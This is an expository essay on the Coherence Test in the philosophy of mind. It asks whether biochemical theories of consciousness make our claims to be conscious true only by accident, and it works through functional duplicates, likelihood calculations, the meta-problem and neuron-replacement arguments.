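# The Coherence Test and biochemical theories of consciousness

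## What the test asks, and which theories it is aimed at

The Coherence Test is an argument in the philosophy of mind about which theories of consciousness can be true. It starts from the fact that people say they are conscious, and it applies mainly to theories that tie consciousness to the chemistry of living cells.

Imagine that Carla is a human with a brain of carbon-based cells, and Silas has a brain of silicon parts organised in the same way. Wherever a state in Carla stores a memory, directs her attention or moves her lips, a state in Silas has matching causes and effects. Both look at a ripe tomato and say, "I am conscious, and I am having an experience of red." Under a theory that consciousness requires sodium and potassium ions to move through proteins in a cell's membrane, Carla is right and Silas is wrong.

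If this theory is right, Carla's claim is true only by luck, because the organisation she shares with Silas is enough to produce the words, and a being organised like her would say them with or without the ingredient that makes her conscious.

The Coherence Test requires that, if a theory of consciousness is true, our claims to be conscious have a non-accidental connection with the consciousness they report. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" is correct when the tank is full, but it shouldn't be trusted, because it would give the same reading if the tank were empty. A working gauge can be slightly off and still be connected with the fuel level, and the test likewise allows for people misdescribing their experiences. The test also doesn't specify the kind of connection. Consciousness might cause the claims, be the very state that causes them, or share a cause with them.

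Tomasik (2014) made a similar demand in *What Knowledge of Consciousness Says about Theories of Consciousness*, arguing that any account of consciousness must explain how we know that we have it, both as a fact about patterns of neurons and as a fact about experience. He thought that functionalism, the view that consciousness requires only the right organisation, did this most simply. A forum commenter, rife, argues that if someone can reproduce behaviour that depends on consciousness without reproducing the material, then consciousness cannot depend on the material, because changing the material does not stop consciousness from being a cause of the behaviour. But this assumes that consciousness plays the same causal role in the original and the reproduction, which a defender of biochemistry will dispute.

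The Coherence Test examines a theory of consciousness, not whether a particular system is conscious. It therefore differs from what Negro and Mudrik call "C-tests", which look for properties that would justify more confidence that a system is conscious. The Coherence Test does not treat Silas's words as evidence about Silas. The ion theory could fail the test, and Silas might still feel nothing for some other reason.

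"Coherence" here means the fit between what a theory implies about consciousness and what it implies about our reports of it. The test does not involve quantum coherence, which some theories of consciousness appeal to. Quantum coherence is a physical condition in which the parts of a quantum state keep definite phase relations and can interfere like waves.

The test more closely resembles the principle of structural coherence, which the philosopher David Chalmers proposed in the 1990s. According to this principle, the structure of experience matches the structure of awareness, by which Chalmers means the information directly available for controlling behaviour and for report. In one of his examples, the colours we experience vary along three dimensions, and the visual system analyses light along three axes. The ion theory is compatible with such a match between experience and awareness in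 every human being, but it can still fail the Coherence Test because the match might be luck.

### The terms of the argument

In this debate, consciousness means subjective experience. A being is conscious when there is something it is like to be in its state. For example, there is something it is like to feel pain while a tooth is drilled. Under a local anaesthetic, the patient is awake during the same drilling but doesn't feel the pain. Philosophers call subjective experience phenomenal consciousness, to distinguish it from wakefulness and from the ability to report on one's surroundings.

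A consciousness-claim is a statement or judgment that one is conscious, or that one's experience has a certain character. "My tooth aches" is a consciousness-claim, and so is the unspoken thought that this coffee tastes more bitter to me than yesterday's. Chalmers (2018) offers more philosophical remarks of his own, such as "Explaining behaviour does not explain consciousness". He treats such reports as facts of human behaviour, and calls the task of explaining them the meta-problem of consciousness. The Coherence Test depends on treating consciousness-claims this way, as events whose causes one can look for before settling what consciousness is.

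A system has a functional property because of what its states do, whatever they are made of. Being a lock is a functional property because a lock is defined by holding a door shut until someone uses the right key or code, whereas being brass depends on the material. The pattern of causes and effects that defines a functional property is called the role, and the physical thing that fills it in a given case is the realizer. Brass pins realize the lock on a front door, while an electromagnet may do so in an office.

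The philosopher Ned Block makes a similar distinction within the brain between computational processes, which fill causal roles, and the "subcomputational" biological realizers that underlie them, according to *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog summary of one of his papers. He admits that a critic can ask whether the realizers are themselves computational on closer inspection, but answers that at some lower level there will be something that is not computational.

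Grain is the level of detail at which one describes a system's functional organisation. A description may stop at outward behaviour or continue down to the interactions of molecules. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, takes a similar approach by assigning its indicators of consciousness to numbered levels.

Grain matters because the argument requires a functional duplicate, which is a system made of different materials that has the same functional organisation as a person at a stated grain. For example, a pocket calculator and a calculator app on a phone are functional duplicates at the grain of keys pressed and digits shown, though the steps in between may have little in common.

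Block has imagined similarly loose duplicates of people. Pautz and Stoljar reproduce two of them in *Introduction*, a survey of his philosophy. In one, a billion people linked by satellite serve as the external brain of an artificial body, and the whole system might be functionally equivalent to you for an hour. The other is Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*, whom Block defines as a "merely superficial functional isomorph of us".

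Silas has to match Carla more closely than Commander Data does. The description that he and Carla share must be detailed enough to include every state that leads to a consciousness-claim, but general enough not to specify the chemistry. It is not obvious that any description meets both requirements. If the description includes molecular interactions, for example, a duplicate of Carla might need the same kinds of molecules that she has.

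### What makes a theory biochemical

Biochemical theories say that consciousness requires a particular low-level biochemical realizer, so the right functional organisation is not enough. The theory about ions is a simple example. Cases like Block's billion people give such theories much of their appeal. Block thinks there is at least an initial reason to doubt that this system would have any experiences. If the doubt is sound, something besides organisation matters, and the chemistry of neurons is an obvious candidate.

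Biochemical theories belong to a larger family, biological naturalism, whose members hold that consciousness depends on properties of living systems. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel distinguishes two versions of this view. The first holds that computers, at least of familiar kinds, cannot achieve some broad functional or behavioural sophistication that consciousness requires. The second holds that a computer might achieve all of that and still not be conscious, because consciousness requires fine-grained processes that the computer lacks. Schwitzgebel finds some ambiguity in the positions of Peter Godfrey-Smith, John Searle and Ned Block, but suggests that one might place Godfrey-Smith with the first version and Searle with the second, and that Block explores both.

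The Coherence Test bears on theories that tie consciousness to what a system is made of, though not on all of them in the same way. Schwitzgebel includes in this group the idea that consciousness needs massively parallel processing, which fast serial processing could not replace. That idea is not a biochemical theory, since silicon parts can also work in parallel.

One of Schwitzgebel's own objections is close to the Coherence Test. If two systems learn, talk, represent themselves and plan equally well, but only one is conscious, then consciousness is no longer an important psychological property. He calls this the "de-psychologization" of consciousness. He thinks it doesn't refute the view but puts the burden of proof on whoever holds it. The Coherence Test covers only one item from that list, the claim to be conscious, and targets a more specific fault: that our reports of consciousness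 would be true only by accident. It leaves open whether consciousness has an important role in learning or planning.

He also objects, independently of the test, that sophisticated aliens have plausibly evolved in many substrates and it would be odd if we were among the few that were conscious. That argument depends on how typical we are likely to be. The Coherence Test would apply even if Carla were the only speaker in the universe, because one could still ask what connects her claim with her experience.

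### Views that are easy to confuse with it

Searle (2000), in *Consciousness*, treats consciousness as a biological phenomenon like any other, and he is well known for holding that brains cause it. That thesis alone is not a biochemical theory, because it does not imply that only brains can cause consciousness, just as the fact that a stove heats a kitchen does not imply that only stoves give off heat. Someone can accept that Carla's neurons cause her experience of red and have no opinion about Silas.

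One can also hold that experiences are brain states in human beings but might be other states elsewhere, just as the head of government is the prime minister in Britain and the president in the United States. The identity theory, on which experiences are brain states, therefore need not exclude consciousness in silicon. Saad (2024), in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, notes that several philosophers sympathetic to such views, including David Lewis, Christopher Hill, David Papineau and Block himself, have at times made concessions to consciousness in non-biological systems.

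Brain science also cannot settle the question by finding a perfect correlate of experience in humans. Suppose that every human experience of red comes with neural state N, and N never occurs without it. In humans, N may also always come with a functional state F. If so, the correlation fits both a theory on which N matters and a theory on which F matters, but the two have different implications for Silas, who has F without N. Saad adds that some machines might be conscious because of silicon states that no human can have.

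Biochemical theories are most often confused with the view that consciousness needs life because only living things can perform certain functions. Saad describes a "tethered" functionalism of this kind, in which experience depends on functional states and the laws of nature tie those states to biology, for instance because only a working brain can produce them. On this view Silas, as described, cannot exist. If he did, he would be conscious, and his claim would be as good as Carla's.

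So the Coherence Test is not an objection to tethered functionalism, which has to be judged on other evidence. Schwitzgebel points out that a defender of the theory must show that some function is necessary for consciousness and that ordinary computers could not realistically achieve it. He doubts that this will be easy. If frogs are conscious, for example, the defender must hold that no ordinary computer could ever match a frog's broad abilities.

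### The thesis at issue

Saad looks for the one claim about biology on which the possibility of conscious AI depends. He settles on what he calls the biological requirement, that having an experience requires having a biological state. The claim is that our laws of nature make this necessary, though experience might occur without biology in a world with different laws.

The requirement is fairly weak, because the biological state need not be sufficient for experience. Saad contrasts it with biological supervenience, the hypothesis that every experience has a biological base, meaning a physical state that is sufficient for the experience under the laws of nature and has no surplus parts. Hybrid theories meet the requirement but are incompatible with biological supervenience. On such a theory, a perceptual experience might depend partly on a brain state and partly on how that state tracks a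 colour in the world, so the brain state would be necessary but not sufficient.

Saad recommends the biological requirement as a focus for the evidence, without defending it, because a view entails the requirement exactly when the view rules out conscious AI for purely biological reasons. The requirement is too broad for the Coherence Test, since tethered functionalism also entails it. The thesis at issue is narrower. It holds that consciousness requires a particular low-level biochemical state, even in a being that already matches a person function for function at the stated grain.

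Some biological theorists identify experience with the biochemical state, others hold that the state grounds it, and dualists can hold that a separate law of nature links the two. On all three views, Silas lacks the state, so what he says is false. If organisation produces the words, then Carla's true statements and Silas's false ones have the same causes.

Much depends on that "if", and it determines the order of work for anyone who applies the test. The first step is to state the argument premise by premise, so that a defender can see what there is to deny. The next is to find out what causes human beings to make claims about consciousness. The property that the theory singles out must also be classified. If the ions matter only through what they do, the theory was functional all along, and a true duplicate of Carla would need something that does the same. The next step is to consider the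 replies. Some defenders answer that in Carla the biochemistry itself causes the claims, and others appeal to evolution, to direct acquaintance with experience or to the meaning of the word "conscious". The last step is to try the test on other theories, because if every theory fails it, failure is no special objection to biochemical theories.

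## The argument step by step, with a worked example

Chalmers (1990) named the Coherence Test in *Consciousness and Cognition*, which he left unpublished because he was never entirely happy with it. He said a completed theory of mind should explain why we are conscious and why we claim and think that we are, and that the two explanations should be substantially related. He did not define "coherence", preferring to apply the test case by case. He first applied it to the theory, which he attributed to Searle and Block, that low-level biochemical processes make us conscious.

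In numbered steps, the argument against such a theory runs as follows:

1. Functional properties cause our consciousness-claims.
2. On the theory, consciousness requires a biochemical property, B.
3. B can vary while those functional properties stay fixed.
4. So, with function fixed, the claims do not vary with consciousness.
5. A theory on which our claims would be right only by accident undercuts the evidence that any theory of consciousness starts from.
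6. So we have reason to reject the theory.

One candidate for B, from Block, is the conversion of the brain's electrical signals into chemical ones and back again as they pass from one neuron to the next. Tomasik quotes Block as saying it would be foolish to assume that this conversion is irrelevant to the physical basis of consciousness. Silas's silicon parts might pass on the same signals without any chemical stage.

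Premise 2 only states the theory under examination, so a defender of the theory has to deny another premise. Chalmers thought premise 1 almost beyond dispute, since cognitive scientists already explain learning and memory through causes and effects, and talking about consciousness is another behaviour. But premise 1 is a claim about human brains, and it needs evidence. Premise 3 is false if B is itself a functional property. *From cacophony to hierarchy* gives premise 3 some support, because it treats a substrate requirement as a limit on what can realize a function, not as a further level of functional description.

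### Which steps are deductive

Step 4 follows deductively from the three premises, but only if "cause" and "can" have the right meaning.

Striking a match causes a flame, but only if there is oxygen. If functional properties caused our claims only in this sense, B might also be necessary, as oxygen is for the flame, and without it we might not make the claims. Premise 1 therefore has to mean that the functional properties are enough to determine whether a being makes the claim. Chalmers assumed this, and had no doubt that a system with the right functional specification would produce the same kind of claims as a brain.

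"Can" in premise 3 must refer to what our own laws of nature allow. Being able to imagine a being with Carla's organisation but without her chemistry isn't enough, because the theory, like Saad's biological requirement, is a claim about those laws. If Silas could exist only under other laws, the theory would have no implications for him.

Carla has the functional properties and B, and she is conscious. If we replace B with something else and keep her functional properties the same, she stops being conscious (premise 2) but still makes the same claim (premise 1). Block seems to accept something close to this. In another passage that Tomasik quotes, Block writes that the machinery of consciousness "has no necessary relation to the biological machinery underlying reporting".

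The philosopher Terence Horgan resisted the inference in 1984. He held that qualia, the felt qualities of experience, are neurophysiological, and he imagined Martians who function as we do but have a different physiology. He suggested that we might find out whether they have qualia by observing whether qualia puzzle them as they puzzle us. Chalmers replied that the Martians would be puzzled either way, because their functional architecture determines whether they are puzzled.

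He also conceded a limit to step 4. The difference between an experience of red and an experience of green is very hard to put into words, so its precise nature might depend on low-level facts that never affect what we say. But we do talk about whether we have such experiences at all, so the argument applies to that and to anything else about experience that we report.

Step 5 applies a norm of evidence rather than a rule of deduction. The norm, illustrated by the stuck fuel gauge, is that you shouldn't rely on a sign that would have appeared anyway. Learning that the gauge is stuck removes your reason for thinking that the tank is full, but it doesn't show that the tank is empty. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater. Looking into the tank and finding it dry would be a rebutting defeater.

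The norm matters here because researchers generally find out which brain states go with an experience by asking people what they experience, or by watching behaviour that stands in for an answer. Someone who accepts the ion theory along with premises 1 and 3 must conclude that people would have given the same answers without the experience. The theory therefore weakens the kind of evidence that it and every other theory of consciousness rely on.

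Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, reach a related result formally. They describe an experiment as a comparison between the experience a theory predicts from, say, brain imaging and the experience a researcher infers from report or behaviour. They show that if prediction and inference are independent, any theory with even a little content is automatically falsified. Carla and Silas illustrate how this can happen. The ion theory implies an experience in one and none in the other, but a researcher who goes by their words will infer the same thing about both, so at least one of the theory's predictions must fail.

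A defender of the ion theory will refuse to infer anything from Silas's words, so he will not regard the theory as falsified. He can do so, but he then needs a reason other than the theory itself for trusting Carla's words and not Silas's. Kleiner and Hoel also show that a theory becomes unfalsifiable if prediction and inference depend strictly on each other, which happens if report or behaviour determines consciousness. The Coherence Test should therefore not require that a claim to be conscious guarantee its own truth.

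Step 5 supports step 6 but doesn't prove it, because other evidence for the theory might make up for the evidence it loses. Step 6 also assumes that our claims to be conscious are mostly true. *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers 2018) sets out a "coincidence argument" that uses nearly the same premises without this assumption. It starts from the premise that something independent of consciousness explains our intuitions about it. If so, those intuitions could be correct only by coincidence. They are not correct by coincidence, so they are not correct. This conclusion supports illusionism, the view that consciousness as we conceive it does not exist. Someone who rejects the coincidence can therefore either reject the biochemical theory or accept illusionism. The Coherence Test leads to rejecting the theory only for people who are more certain that they are conscious than that the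 theory is true.

### Four hundred beings

Step 4 holds function fixed. On a biochemical theory, our claims can still be related to consciousness when function varies, as an example with numbers shows.

Let F be the functional organisation that produces claims to be conscious. Imagine 400 beings, counting even stones as beings, with 100 for each combination of having or lacking F and B. A being claims to be conscious exactly when it has F.

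| 100 of each | Has F | Has B | Makes the claim | Conscious if B alone is enough | Conscious if F and B are both needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People like Carla | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Duplicates like Silas | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Living tissue in a dish | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Stones | no | no | no | no | no |

The likelihood ratio is the share of conscious beings that make the claim, divided by the share of unconscious beings that make it. At a ratio of 1, hearing the claim should not change anyone's mind about whether a being is conscious. The correlation between the claim and consciousness runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that they occur together as often as they would by chance.

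Suppose first that B alone is enough for consciousness. Then 200 beings, the Carlas and the dishes of tissue, are conscious, and half of them make the claim. The other 200 are unconscious, and half of them make it too. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.5, which is 1, and the correlation is 0, so in this case the claim is worthless as evidence of consciousness.

This version is not attractive, because it implies that tissue in a dish is conscious. A defender can avoid that by requiring F as well as B. Then only the 100 Carlas are conscious, and all of them make the claim. Of the 300 unconscious beings, only the 100 duplicates, or one third, make the claim. The ratio of the two rates is 1 divided by 1/3, or 3.

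To get the correlation, let *a* be the number of conscious beings that make the claim, *b* the conscious ones that don't, *c* the unconscious ones that do, and *d* the unconscious ones that don't. The formula is

(*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)].

With *a* = 100, *b* = 0, *c* = 100 and *d* = 200, this gives 20,000 divided by about 34,641, or 0.58.

So on the more plausible version of the theory, claims and consciousness are fairly well correlated. The odds that a randomly chosen one of the 400 is conscious are 1 to 3. If it makes the claim, the ratio of 3 raises those odds to 1 to 1.

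But the whole improvement is due to F. The claim shows that the being has F, which rules out the tissue and the stones. That leaves 100 Carlas and 100 duplicates, all of whom make the claim. Among these 200, the claim is certain whether or not the speaker is conscious, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The correlation is undefined within this group because everyone in it makes the claim. The final odds are even because half the beings with F also have B.

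The likelihood ratio of 3 also depends on how many silent things we count. If we add 900 more dishes of tissue and 900 more stones, all 100 conscious beings still make the claim, but only 100 of the 2,100 unconscious ones do. The likelihood ratio rises to 21 and the correlation to about 0.69. Yet a being that makes the claim still has a one in two chance of being conscious, and we have learned nothing new about Silas. The claim might serve as one of Negro and Mudrik's "C-tests" because it would distinguish Carla from a stone, but it could not distinguish her from Silas.

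If we remove everything that lacks B from the original 400, only the Carlas and the tissue remain. If consciousness needs both F and B, the Carlas are conscious and make the claim, the tissue is not conscious and does not make it, and the correlation is 1. Humans are in this position, because we all have B, and one reply to the test starts from that fact.

A doorbell behaves in the same way. It rings whichever hand a visitor uses to press it. A ring is good evidence that a left-handed visitor is at the door rather than nobody, but it is no evidence about which hand pressed the button. In a town where everyone is left-handed, rings would be perfectly correlated with left-handed visitors, even though the bell would still ring for either hand.

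So "uncorrelated" is strictly true only of B's own contribution to consciousness, and only across cases in which B varies. A critic who tells a biochemical theorist that human claims would be uncorrelated with human consciousness is wrong, and the theorist can point to the correlation of 1.

### What "by accident" has to mean

If the charge that our claims are "right only by accident" doesn't mean that they lack correlation with consciousness, it could mean either that consciousness has no part in the causal explanation of those claims or that we have no justification for believing them.

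Chalmers sets out the charge about justification as a "debunking argument". Its premises are that our beliefs about consciousness are not justified if a correct explanation of them is independent of consciousness, and that there is such an explanation. It concludes that the beliefs are not justified. Chalmers compares it with arguments that explain belief in gods without appealing to gods. He rejects it, in part because he thinks it relies on something like a causal account of justification. He holds that we are directly acquainted with our experiences, and that this acquaintance justifies our beliefs about them, whatever caused those beliefs.

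The Coherence Test does not need this charge. Someone may be fully justified in believing that her tooth aches, by acquaintance or in some other way, and it can still be a coincidence that she says "my tooth aches" when it does. Chalmers notes that his coincidence argument avoids the objection from acquaintance because it concerns coincidence, not justification. The evidence in step 5 is also largely public. A researcher with a brain scanner relies on her volunteer's report of a toothache, because she is not acquainted with the toothache itself.

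The argument needs a strong form of the charge about explanation. Chalmers distinguishes several ways in which an explanation of a belief can be independent of what the belief is about. The explanation may not mention the thing, or it may describe events that could have occurred without it. Neither kind of independence undermines the belief by itself. A neuroscientist could explain your belief that there is a table in front of you by describing only your brain, and the same brain events could occur in a hallucination. This doesn't undermine your belief as long as a table did in fact cause those events. To undermine it, one would have to show that the table played no causal role and that nothing in the explanation makes up the table or is made up of it.

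Step 4 shows only that the claims could occur without consciousness. To reach the accident in step 5, the critic must add that B plays no part in causing our own claims. Some defenders say that Carla's chemistry itself causes her words. If they are right, step 4 may be true without undermining their theory.

The critic must also rule out connections other than causation. *Hidden Qualia*, a paper on whether we might have experiences that introspection misses, notes that introspection could track experience without any causal relation between them, through a "pre-established harmony". The phrase comes from Leibniz, who compared mind and body to two clocks that agree, without affecting each other, because their maker built them to keep the same time. A biochemical theorist could pass the test in this way by finding something that coordinates B with our disposition to make the claims, such as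 a common cause of both.

*Consciousness and Coincidence* (Pautz 2020) also questions whether the match is lucky at all. Pautz supposes that experiences are identical to certain carbon-based states, which also carry out the computations behind our reports. In another history of the universe, creatures very like us evolve with silicon states in the same roles. They make the same reports, but on this theory they have only "ersatz-experiences", not experiences. Pautz sees no deep luck here, as there would be if a monkey typed a line of Shakespeare, because their beliefs about their ersatz-experiences are as reliably true as our beliefs about our experiences, and the only difference is that our states contain carbon.

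Pautz is right that luck does not follow from step 4 alone. But his example works because he treats the difference between the two sets of states as trivial, so that ours are no better than theirs in value or as a source of knowledge. A defender of biochemistry who takes that line avoids the charge of luck at a price, because denying that Silas is conscious then denies him very little. If instead the difference is a grave one, so that Carla can suffer and Silas can't, the question returns of why beings who would say "I am suffering" in either case happen to be the kind who do. (Pautz doesn't accept the identity theory himself, because he thinks that experiences are distinct from the neural states beneath them.)

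### How much the conclusion claims

A theory can fail the test without contradicting itself. Suppose that consciousness needs both F and B, that F alone produces the claims, and that nobody ever builds a Silas. In that world, everyone who has ever claimed to be conscious had both properties, so every such claim was true. This description is consistent, and logic alone cannot rule out that it fits our world. Chalmers acknowledged that one cannot prove that a correct theory must pass the test, and that a failure is logically possible, though "inelegant and unlikely".

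In 1975 the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker proposed a forerunner of this argument with a stronger conclusion, that a functional duplicate without qualia is impossible. He argued that we know about our qualia, that the qualia cause this knowledge, and that removing them would therefore change the causal structure. Block disputed the argument, and Shoemaker replied in *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*. The Coherence Test requires only the weaker claim that a theory which allows such duplicates has a problem with its evidence.

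The problem appears when we compare the theory that consciousness needs both F and B with the theory that F is enough. On both theories, F produces our claims, so both predict the claims that people actually make. The claims therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two theories and don't support adding B. They don't count against it either, so the critic can't just cite them and has to appeal to the norm in step 5.

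The coincidence counts for more the more easily beings with F could have arisen without B. Both sides accept that our claims to be conscious are true. Suppose that half of the ways in which beings with F might have arisen would have involved B. The resulting speakers are right in every case if F is enough for consciousness, but in only half if B is needed too. The truth of our claims then favours the simpler theory, on which F is enough, but only weakly, by 2 to 1. If one way in a hundred would have involved B, the ratio is 100 to 1. If all of them would have, it is 1 to 1 and there is no coincidence. Nobody knows the true proportion, but a defender of the biochemical theory who thinks that all the materials available to evolution bring B along will put it near 100%.

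Tomasik presents a dialogue on this point, aimed at theories that treat consciousness as something beyond function. His opponent objects that coincidences can be true. Tomasik replies that they usually aren't, and that Occam's razor favours a theory without them. He then concedes that relying on Occam's razor for a question no one can test is something of a leap of faith.

Experiments on people would not easily supply the missing support. Suppose a drug stops B in a volunteer's brain. If she reports that her experience is fading, the drug has changed what she says, so by premise 1 it has also changed her functional properties, and the experiment has not isolated B. If she reports no difference, a defender can say that her experience has gone and only the reports remain, while a critic can say that B never mattered. As long as premise 1 holds, her reports could not distinguish B's contribution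 from that of the functions it serves.

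## Finding out what causes our claims to be conscious

According to Premise 1, functional properties cause our claims to be conscious and are enough to determine whether a being makes such claims. One way to check this is to trace a single claim back to its causes.

### From the lips back to the judgment

Carla says, "My tooth aches." The sound is a pattern of pressure in the air, which she makes by pushing breath past her vocal folds and shaping it with her tongue and lips. Muscles move these parts, and a muscle fibre contracts because a nerve ending releases the chemical acetylcholine onto it. The nerve ending releases it because an electrical impulse has arrived from the brainstem, which is responding to signals from the motor areas of the cortex. Slightly earlier, Carla's brain put the sounds of the words in order, and before that it selected "aches" rather than "throbs". The words express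 a judgment about her own state, and signals from an inflamed nerve in her tooth helped to cause that judgment.

Scientists understand the end of this chain, near the muscles, far better than the beginning. Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, point out that a person's report of her state also depends on categorisation, memory, decision, language and the setting in which someone asks for it, and may leave out information that still affects what she does. For example, Carla might tell a dentist that her tooth is fine because she wants to go home, but keep chewing on the other side.

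Even where the details are missing, there is a general reason to expect a physical explanation. Causal closure is the thesis that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The movement of Carla's tongue is a physical event with a cause, so by closure it has a sufficient physical cause, in this case the arrival of impulses at the muscle. That arrival is a physical event too, so the same reasoning applies to it, and then to whatever came before it. Repeating the step takes us back through the planning of the sentence to the brain events behind the judgment, and at no point does something non-physical have to fill a gap. (If some of these events are partly random, physical causes fix the probabilities instead.)

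Closure is a general thesis that people accept because physicists and physiologists haven't needed any non-physical causes. Nobody has confirmed it by measuring every cause of a sentence. Closure also doesn't rule out consciousness having effects. If consciousness is a physical process in the brain, it may be one of the causes in Carla's chain.

Someone can accept that the physical world is causally closed without being a materialist. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) argues for a form of dualism, on which consciousness is not physical, but he doesn't dispute causal closure or that behaviour has a physical explanation.

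Other dualists do reject closure. Descartes held that the mind drives the brain through the pineal gland, and some philosophers today think that consciousness affects the brain by making quantum systems settle into one of their possible states. Yet Chalmers notes that these views may still allow much the same sort of explanation. If a non-physical mind carried out a computation and affected the brain only through the result, one could explain what people say by describing the computation, without mentioning consciousness. Premise 1 could still hold in that case, because it concerns the pattern of causes and not what they are made of. It would fail if the mind's effects on the brain followed no pattern.

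### Explaining the claims without mentioning consciousness

In everyday life, we can explain why Carla says that her tooth aches by saying that it does, but that doesn't help here because the nature of the ache is in dispute. In setting out the meta-problem, Chalmers therefore asks for an explanation in "topic-neutral" terms, meaning one that doesn't mention consciousness, experience or anything equivalent. It may mention neurons, computations, the evolution of the brain, or how a system represents itself.

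He also separates ordinary reports, such as "I am feeling pain now", from what he calls problem reports, such as "I can't see how consciousness could be physical". Strictly, the meta-problem is about problem reports. The Coherence Test concerns both kinds, but ordinary reports matter more to it because researchers rely on them to find out what people experience.

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory is one candidate solution. Attention is the process by which the brain handles some signals more fully at the expense of others. A brain can control its attention better if it has a model of what its attention is doing, much as it can control an arm better if it keeps track of where the arm is. The model can leave out neurons and the competition between signals. When Carla attends to an apple, it represents a simple relation of awareness between her and the apple. If someone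 asks what she is aware of, her speech draws on this model. She says that she is aware of the apple but doesn't mention competing signals, because the model contains nothing about them.

This is a reasonable explanation of the ordinary claim. It accounts for why we make the claim, why awareness seems simple to us, and why a brain would contain such a model. There is also some evidence for the link with attention. Thorat and Chopra reviewed experiments that compared how people use information when they are aware of it and when they are not, while trying to rule out the possibility that people simply had less information when they were unaware. Awareness made the clearest difference to the control of attention. People could still do some other things without awareness, such as linking a feature to its location. However, Thorat and Chopra acknowledge that awareness and control of attention might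 go together without sharing a mechanism.

The theory explains problem reports less well. According to Chalmers, Graziano sometimes says that the model represents awareness as "ethereal", but doesn't really explain why it should. A model can be simplified without being puzzling. I can tell that I believe Canberra is in Australia without knowing anything about the neurons involved, yet the belief doesn't seem mysterious in the way a toothache does. Chalmers raises this difficulty against many proposed solutions, including some he likes.

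Chalmers has two further worries. People accept fairly easily that colours, as we see them, are not really on the surfaces of objects, but find it much harder to accept that their pains are not real. If both are just simplified representations, the theory needs to explain this difference. We also seem to be aware of things we are not attending to, which suggests that the model represents perception in general. Chalmers would adapt the theory along those lines and add a sense of being directly acquainted with our experiences. He admits that even this version is in some respects closer to a fuller description of what needs explaining than to an explanation.

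Even if someone filled all these gaps, philosophers would still disagree about what remained. Frankish (2019), in *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, defends the illusionist answer that nothing more would need explaining. White (2020), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, argues that work on the meta-problem will probably not make consciousness itself any easier to explain. The Coherence Test doesn't depend on who is right, because they disagree about what follows once we know what causes the claims.

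The kind of explanation that Graziano offers matters for premise 1 because it refers to signals, a model, control and speech, all of which a silicon system could have. Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris have built a very simple program, based on a theorem prover, whose reports resemble human ones in some structural respects. Chalmers thinks that more sophisticated programs like this could help to test solutions to the meta-problem. But a program that produces the right words shows only one way to produce them, and humans may do it differently.

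### Physical causes and functional causes

A biochemical theorist can accept everything so far and still reject premise 1. Acetylcholine and the ions that carry nerve impulses are physical, so a full physical explanation of Carla's words would include a lot of chemistry. Causal closure implies that the physical causes are enough to produce her words, but premise 1 requires that the functional organisation of those causes be enough, whatever they are made of.

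A thought experiment helps to separate the two. In it, we replace Carla's neurons one at a time with silicon parts until no neurons are left. Each part affects the rest of her body exactly as the original neuron would have, whatever signals reach it. Carla will go on saying that her tooth aches.

To see why, divide time into small steps. Let *h*(*t*) be the complete history, up to time *t*, of the signals passing between the parts of Carla's nervous system and reaching it from outside. Each neuron *i* follows some rule, *fᵢ*, that determines what it sends out next:

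*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) = *fᵢ*(*h*(*t*)).

The silicon part is made of a different material but follows the same rule. If the original brain and the altered one have the same history up to time *t*, every part sends the same signals at *t* + 1. If the input from outside is also the same, the histories still match at *t* + 1, and we can repeat the argument for *t* + 2. The muscles therefore receive the same signals throughout, and Carla's lips form the same words. If neurons are noisy, the rule gives probabilities, and Carla is as likely to say each sentence as she was before.

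This is nearly true by definition, so nobody has to perform the operation to know the result. It is useful because it identifies the facts about neurons that the claims depend on. A change in a neuron's chemistry that doesn't alter any of the rules can't alter any word of the claims. Whether a silicon part could follow the same rule as a neuron is a separate question, which bears on premise 3. The argument also doesn't show that Carla's chemistry does nothing, because it may be what carries out the rules in her brain.

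The replacement preserves the words and the internal states that lead to them, but perhaps not their meaning. Chalmers thinks our beliefs about consciousness are partly made up of consciousness itself. If so, a duplicate without consciousness would have only what he calls "quasi-phenomenal" judgments, which could play the same role in producing speech. Premise 1 is therefore best supported when we apply it to what people say and are disposed to say.

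### Does the experience continue too?

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) used the same replacements to make a more ambitious argument, that functional organisation fully determines conscious experience. If he is right, Silas is conscious and biochemical theories are false.

*How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) sets out the reasoning in detail. Dave is watching a loud and colourful basketball game. Robot has the same fine-grained functional organisation as Dave but is made entirely of silicon chips. To refute the claim that Robot has no experience, we first assume it is true. We can then imagine a long series of beings between Dave and Robot, each with one more neuron replaced than the last. Experience must disappear somewhere along the series.

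Consciousness might disappear all at once, so that replacing one particular neuron ended a vivid experience. Chalmers finds this hard to believe, because it would require an abrupt break in the laws of nature unlike any we know of, and the point where the break occurred would be arbitrary.

The alternative is that experience fades. Joe is halfway along the series. Dave sees bright red and yellow uniforms and hears the crowd roar, but Joe sees only tepid pink and murky brown and hears a distant rumble. Joe still says that the colours are bright and the noise is deafening, because his functional organisation is the same as Dave's. If that organisation also determines what he notices, he can't notice the mistake. Chalmers thinks it very implausible that a rational being who is functioning properly could be so badly mistaken about his own experience. Having rejected both possibilities, he concludes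 that Robot is conscious.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that a being like Joe would know his own experience. According to Mogensen, Block answers that the processes Joe uses to examine his experience are misfiring. Replying that Joe functions just as well as Dave does not help, because this assumes that functioning well depends only on organisation, which Block denies. Mogensen also mentions Anton syndrome, in which people who are blind fail to notice it. These patients show that a person can be wrong about something as basic as whether he is seeing. But they have brain damage that changes how they function, so they are not quite like Joe.

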